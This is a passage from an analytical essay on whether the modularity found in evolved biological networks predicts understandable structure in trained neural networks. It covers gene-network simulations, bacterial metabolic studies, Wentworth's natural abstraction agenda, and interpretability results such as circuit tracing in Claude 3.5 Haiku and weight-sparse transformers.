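They proposed that modules evolve when one network has to produce different patterns of gene activity in different parts of the body. In their simulations, populations of ten-gene networks evolved for 500 generations to produce one pattern, then for 1,500 more to produce that pattern and a second. Five genes had the same activity in both patterns, and the other five did not. Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations, and the modules tended to separate the two groups of genes. In one example, Q rose from 0.18 to 0.39, or from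 −0.1 (slightly less modular than random) to 0.7 when normalised. Adding a third pattern raised modularity further. Modularity did not rise when all ten genes differed between the two patterns. This supports the explanation that selection removes connections between genes whose activity has to change and genes whose activity has to stay the same.

The two patterns were simultaneous goals rather than alternating ones, which may matter. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) describes simulated hosts and parasites in which the target pattern kept alternating. Modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters, even when only half of the genes took part in the contest. This is another case in which alternating targets failed to produce modules, but it does not show that alternation was the cause, because the model also differed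 from Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's in other ways, including how it represented the strength of gene interactions.

In *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, goals vary between places instead of over time. Circuits evolved in four connected localities. When all four had the same goal and no population died out, a non-modular circuit of 11 gates evolved, the smallest that could meet the goal. Modular circuits evolved when the localities had different but related goals and local populations sometimes went extinct. The extinctions favored circuits that could adapt quickly to the vacant places.

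Modularity may also depend on how mutations work. According to *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, simulations usually mutate the strength of a connection by adding a random number, but multiplying by one is closer to what biological mutations do. Multiplying a connection that is near zero tends to leave it near zero. When particular groups of inputs affected particular groups of outputs, multiplication led to modular structure and addition did not. Part of Wentworth's puzzle may therefore come from an unrealistic mutation rule in genetic algorithms.

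Modules might appear without selection for them. Copying part of a network makes the network more modular, much as gene duplication produced many of the bi-fans in yeast. In *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012) reviewed such neutral theories alongside selective ones and found no consensus. They objected that neutral theories cannot explain why modules persist when better non-modular designs exist. They also cited evidence that *E. coli* acquired most of its transcription factors from other organisms rather than by duplication.

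These simulations make modularity much less mysterious than it looked when every genetic algorithm seemed to produce non-modular designs. But since so many conditions can produce modules, a simulation that produces them is weak evidence that its mechanism operated in real organisms.

### Testing the idea in bacteria

Wentworth wrote that he had seen no quantitative evidence that varying goals are a realistic model of biological evolution, and relied on examples. One was bacteria that swim towards or away from chemicals. They have separate components for sensing, processing and motion, and different species need these in different combinations. But Alon's group had published a quantitative test in 2007.

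*Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) compares the metabolic networks of 117 bacterial species. In these networks, the nodes are the substances a cell processes and the connections are chemical reactions. The paper sorts the species into six kinds of habitat, from the most constant (living only in or on a host) to the most variable (soil). Modularity rose with habitat variability (correlation 0.63).

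Bacteria in variable habitats also tend to have larger networks, which could have produced the correlation. Parter and colleagues shrank every network to 60 nodes and still found a correlation of 0.59. But when they statistically removed the effect of size, it fell to 0.24, so habitat accounted for only about 6% of the remaining variation. The comparison also depends mostly on the difference between 35 host-bound species and 70 species in the two middle-to-high classes, since only three of the 117 lived in soil.

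Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the analysis for 115 of the species with a newer and fuller database of reactions and found a correlation of −0.03 between habitat variability and modularity. The same method gave 0.31 with an older version of the database, so it could detect a correlation when the data contained one. The newer database tended to add whole pathways to the networks of host-bound bacteria. In species from more variable habitats, more of the new connections were between substances already in the network, which probably made those networks less modular. Takemoto concluded that the original finding was probably due to missing reactions. He also reported that Zhou and Nakhleh had found no correlation in a larger set of species that included organisms other than bacteria.

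This removes the main statistical support for varying goals in nature, but it does not refute the theory. Takemoto himself doubted that the six habitat classes capture how variable a habitat is. The classes also don't measure whether the changes are modular, as the theory requires. A habitat in which everything changes at once could be highly variable without favouring modules.

One of Parter and colleagues' examples does not depend on the correlation. *E. coli* has separate pathways for making histidine, an amino acid, and purines, which are components of DNA. Both pathways can produce the same intermediate substance. *Buchnera*, a related bacterium that lives inside aphids, always has to make histidine for its host, and its purine pathway takes the intermediate from the histidine pathway instead of making its own. The pathways have partly merged, as the theory predicts when goals stop varying.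 However, *Buchnera* could have ended up with the same arrangement simply by losing spare genes.

### The ribosome

In *Evolution of Modularity*, Wentworth uses the ribosome as an example of what happens when goals do not vary. Every cell needs it to do almost exactly the same job, so the theory predicts a non-modular design. Wentworth says that most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. This is a little too strong, because the small subunit reads the RNA and the large one joins amino acids into a protein. His description is more plausible within each subunit.

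Yet the ribosome is also one of the review's best examples of a mechanism people understand. Biologists explained its accuracy by kinetic proofreading, without first finding a separate job for each piece. The explanation is based on the order and speed of the steps a molecule goes through, and it would work equally well if many pieces contributed to each step. It covers only one thing the ribosome does and doesn't explain why most of the pieces are there. But it shows that a system can contain structure people understand without being modular.

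## The extension to trained neural networks

Wentworth's review mentions neural networks only in passing, but readers who supported it in the 2019 Review emphasised the connection more. One wrote that if evolved mechanisms tend to be comprehensible, it is much easier to imagine making advanced AI safe by inspecting its internal workings. Interpretability research aims to do this by explaining a trained network's behaviour from what happens inside it.

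A neural network consists of simple units called neurons that pass numbers to each other. Each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one neuron affects the next. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the network's score on some objective. Like natural selection, this process does not favour results that people can understand.

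### The general claim

Wentworth generalised the argument in a later comment under *Evolution of Modularity*. He said two ideas unify that post, the review and several of his other essays. One is that the universe has a simplifying structure, which lets people reason about large things without tracking every detail. The other is that goal-oriented systems tend to evolve modules that reflect this structure. If both are true, organisms, brains and machine-learning systems should develop similar modules, since they deal with the same world. People who know the environment in which a system evolved or was trained should then be able to interpret its parts.

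This extension goes well beyond the review, where Wentworth did not claim to know what kind of structure biologists would find. He acknowledged that the view needed a formal model that people could test, for example by checking whether different systems learn similar features.

The idea about the universe became the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a summary that drops most details of a system but keeps what matters for predicting things elsewhere. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims: many kinds of minds that arise through selection will converge on roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones humans use, and they mostly consist of information that stays relevant far away.

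His standard example, which he repeats in *The Plan* (2025), is a gas in a box. Collisions amplify any uncertainty about the molecules' motion until only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help to predict anything. Any observer would end up with the same three quantities. Wentworth has also proved a more general result, the telephone theorem. In a world where things directly affect only their neighbours, information that remains relevant over a long distance must be almost perfectly conserved along the way. But the theorem describes the world, and he said in the interview that his mathematics did not yet cover which minds would converge.

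Wentworth hopes to connect claims about the world to claims about the inside of a mind through what he calls selection theorems, which are general results about the properties of systems produced by selection, such as when and why they become modular. Good performance does not guarantee understandable structure. He points out that a system could encrypt its inputs, work on what looks like noise, decrypt the result, and still behave perfectly.

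Wentworth expects the structure to come from two other properties of the solutions that evolution and training find. Broad solutions keep working when the genes or weights change a little, so they fill more of the search space and are easier to find. Robust solutions keep working when the environment changes a little. The circuits described as robust in the review are closer to what he now calls broad, because they tolerate changes in their own molecule counts.

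### From *E. coli* to "The Plan"

Wentworth told AXRP that one of his starting points was how *E. coli* finds sugar. The cell's sensors are too noisy to show which way to go at any moment, so it tracks the sugar concentration over time. It keeps swimming while the concentration rises, and when the concentration falls, it tumbles into a random new direction. Biologists describe the cell as having a model of its surroundings and a goal, but their equations contain only concentrations and rates. Wentworth wants a method for finding the model and the goal in such equations. He could then apply that method to neural networks.

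He tried a simple version on published equations for this behaviour, searching them for an embedded probabilistic model. The results were extremely unstable because his definition left too many ways to match a model to the equations. He concluded that the definition omitted constraints people rely on when they intuitively describe a cell as having goals. The mechanism is well understood, so the failure suggests that explaining how a circuit works is a different task from identifying what it represents.

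Wentworth based his yearly research plans on these questions. In the first, *The Plan* (2021), he asked "Is an e-coli an agent?" alongside similar questions about trained networks. He proposed to work out abstraction first and then selection theorems, including one for modularity. He expected the field to have a general roadmap and tools in about five years, and put the chance of solving alignment (getting AI to pursue what people value) in time at better than even. A reader commenting on *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022) wrote that "if you solve abstraction, you solve interpretability", along with several other alignment problems.

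In the 2023 version, he used Alon's book to answer people who think the world is too complicated at every scale for the parts of a network ever to have clear meanings. He argued that biology and neural networks both look impossible to understand when researchers choose the units of analysis in advance instead of discovering them. A commenter doubted that similar pressures lead to similar units. A fish's fin and a dolphin's flipper do much the same job, but the fin is a row of parallel rays and the flipper is a modified foreleg with finger bones. This is consistent with the evidence from cells, where several different circuits can filter out a short signal.

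The 2025 version of *The Plan* still aims for interpretability that works reliably on new systems, followed by a search through an AI's concepts for one that would make a good goal to give it. The main progress since 2023 is on "natural latents", which are summaries that can be recovered from many different parts of a system and that account for everything those parts have in common. This work is again about the world, and Wentworth calls the question of how a network comes to represent its environment "wide open". The part of the theory for which cells were supposed to be evidence is therefore the least developed, and the five years he allowed in 2021 are nearly over. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work in this area.

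Another objection concerns the concepts that matter most for safety. A commenter on the 2025 plan argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work, so an AI with a different design may not form them even if it shares our concepts of gases and trees.

### Whether the argument carries over

The argument from cells to networks has four premises:

1. Cells contain structure that people can understand, although nothing selected them for it.
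2. This happens because selection for function in a structured world tends to produce such structure.
3. Training resembles natural selection in the ways that matter here.
4. Researchers can find enough of the structure in a network to be useful.

Alon's circuits are good evidence about what cells contain, but weaker evidence about why those circuits are understandable. If the cause is some condition found only in cells, trained neural networks may not have understandable circuits.

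Noise is one such condition. It rules out most designs for a cell, but a trained network computes practically the same output whenever it gets the same input. Some training methods add noise, however. Dropout, for instance, switches off a random set of neurons at each training step, so the network cannot depend too much on any one of them.

Another difference is that connections can use up resources in an organism. In a standard network, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, no matter how far apart a diagram would place them, and using a connection takes no extra resources. Many training methods penalise the squares of the weights, but the same kind of penalty worked against modularity in Kashtan's solvable model.

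Organisms face changing goals, while a neural network usually trains on one fixed objective. A language model's objective is to predict the next piece of text, but the text varies widely, and predicting much of it requires the same skills, such as grammar or arithmetic. Training on such text is more like the simulations in which one gene network had to produce several patterns than those in which the goal kept switching.

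The difference that troubles interpretability researchers most is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A transcription factor usually senses one condition, so biologists start with a much better list of parts. But interpretability researchers can read and change every weight in a network, while biologists still have incomplete maps of *E. coli*.

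Evolution and training both proceed by small steps. A commenter on the 2025 plan argued that this favours solutions made of pieces that are each useful on their own. The time needed to find a piece grows exponentially with the number of parts that must be in place before it does anything, so a solution with 1,000 parts is much faster to find if its largest such piece has only 50. The commenter had not worked this out rigorously, and pieces that a network learns separately could still become entangled later. But the argument gives a reason to expect such pieces in both kinds of system that doesn't depend on noise or a penalty on connections.

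The biology is a good reason to look for understandable structure in trained neural networks, but the two kinds of system differ in too many ways for it to be a reliable guide to how much there is. Direct evidence from networks matters more than the comparison with biology.

### Early measurements of modularity

When Wentworth generalised his argument, he cited findings of "considerable modularity" in trained networks. One early study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), examined image classifiers stripped of most of their weakest connections. It compared each network with 320 copies made by shuffling the weights within each layer. Every network trained on pictures of clothing was more modular than all its copies, as were two-thirds of those trained on handwritten digits. For small colour photographs, only one network in ten was, and five were less modular than every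 copy. Even the modular networks were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Filan, Casper and colleagues extended this work in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). They divided each network into 12 groups of neurons and added up the share of each group's connection strength that led outside the group. Simple untrained networks scored 10.2 to 10.4 out of 12, so about 86% of an average group's connection strength went to other groups. Training usually lowered the score.

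Comparisons with shuffled copies gave mixed results. Six large, widely used image classifiers were reliably more modular than 99 of 100 copies. A medium-sized network trained on the colour photographs usually was not, unless training included both dropout and the removal of connections. Dropout also made the simplest networks more modular than their copies, as one would expect if noise favours separate parts.

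Filan and colleagues also tested whether a task with separate parts produces modules. They trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version the digits were the same, and the network had to name the digit. In the other the digits were unrelated, and the network had to add them and give the last digit of the sum. Networks trained to add were more modular than the others relative to their shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms. This modestly supports Wentworth's idea that modules reflect the environment.

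These studies looked only at weights and explained none of the networks' behaviour. Whether they found modularity may also depend on the measure. The AI Safety Camp team that failed to replicate the retina experiment relayed a warning from Daniel Filan that he and his colleagues had repeated their experiments with a different measure and found no more modularity than chance would produce. The team was also finding that one measure could show significant modularity where another showed none.

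Filan also hosts AXRP, where Wentworth told him that the usual modularity scores were "hacky" and that a good one would measure the information flowing between parts. Wentworth still thought that a high score meant a network was fairly modular, but Filan's later result makes that inference hard to rely on.

### Tracing circuits in a language model

Later researchers looked for understandable mechanisms without first dividing the network into modules. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024 and far less capable than the models of late 2026. To get around superposition, they trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made up of 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts. For each prompt, they mapped which features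 influenced which, then tested the map by changing features in the original model.

In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

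The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly. Citing Alon, Lindsey and colleagues call this combination of direct and indirect paths a coherent feed-forward loop and say that such paths are common. The resemblance to *E. coli* is weaker than the shared term suggests. Influence in these maps runs only from earlier steps to later ones, so any three features that are all connected to one another automatically form a feed-forward loop. How often these loops appear would mean little without a comparison with random maps. The method also makes connections that skip layers more prominent. The loop's best-known use in cells depends on a protein building up slowly, which has no obvious equivalent when a network computes a single word.

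The maps gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, their findings covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, gives more detail on the gaps. On a test that excluded easy cases, the best substitute for a smaller model predicted the same next token (a word or part of one) as the original only half the time. For each prompt they study, the researchers add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but the substitute may still reach them in a different way. The method also doesn't explain attention, the process that determines which earlier words the model takes information from.

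The maps are large, too. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes to a tenth while losing 20% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. Lindsey and colleagues call "massive complexity" their most consistent finding and think that only an overwhelmingly large map could describe the model faithfully. Wentworth had similarly raised the possibility that the shortest full description of an organism might not fit in a human brain. Haiku contains understandable structure, as cells do, but this doesn't mean people can understand most of what it does.

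### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network can perform perfectly while its internal workings are disorganised. Its main example is a small network that draws a skull by calculating the colour of each point from its position. This network evolved on Picbreeder, a website that showed users 15 images at a time and let them choose which to breed from, with no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to draw the same skull.

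The two networks produce practically identical pictures. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight can make the mouth taller while leaving the rest of the skull intact. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final output, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call this organisation "fractured", because the network computes one idea separately in several places, and "entangled", because it mixes that idea with things that should be independent. They compare it to spaghetti code, as a commenter on Wentworth's review had done with biology.

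The researchers can display each neuron's complete behaviour as an image, so missing data cannot explain the disorder. They also found disorder in combinations of neurons, which makes it less likely that they chose the wrong units of analysis.

The cause of the difference is harder to identify, because the evolved network also grew from smaller ones, and people chose its ancestors for the pictures they liked. Kumar and colleagues do not attribute the disorder to gradient descent alone. They expect evolution to produce similar disorder when it selects for a single fixed goal, which would fit the messy designs that genetic algorithms usually produce.

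They studied only three such pictures in depth and extended their claim to language models mostly by analogy. In one of their examples, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. This shows that the model behaved inconsistently, but not what happened inside it. By contrast, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same addition features in arithmetic problems and in very different contexts. Fracturing is therefore not universal in language models, though it could still be common.

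### Training with few connections

If ordinary training does not reliably produce understandable circuits, researchers can try to change the training so that it does. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then searched for the smallest part of the network that could do each of 20 simple tasks.

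These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same overall performance. Replacing everything outside a circuit with average values preserved performance on the task, and removing the circuit severely damaged it. One circuit, with only 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a piece of quoted text in code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers which kind it is, and a later step copies that information to the end of the text.

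Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is a demanding test of an explanation, and the dense models' matching error suggests that they share some mechanisms with sparse ones.

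Only a small part of these networks has been explained so far. Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, taking about a day for each, and chose them because they looked simple. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified description omits other components that have 1,217 more connections. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so the researchers do not expect the method to produce state-of-the-art models. They made some progress in linking sparse models to existing dense ones, but call those results preliminary.

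The result partly supports the argument from biology and partly counts against it. It agrees with Clune's finding that limiting connections helps to produce separate parts. But the researchers had to impose the limit. Selecting for performance alone did not produce circuits this small, since dense models that performed equally well had much larger ones.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports a similar contrast for single weights. The study covers one of Gao's models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and another dense model, Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had explanations that passed the study's two tests, but this was not true of the dense models. Explanations of single weights do not show how the weights combine to produce a behaviour, so even the sparse models are not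 fully explained. Wentworth's prediction was about networks in general, and most networks in use are dense.
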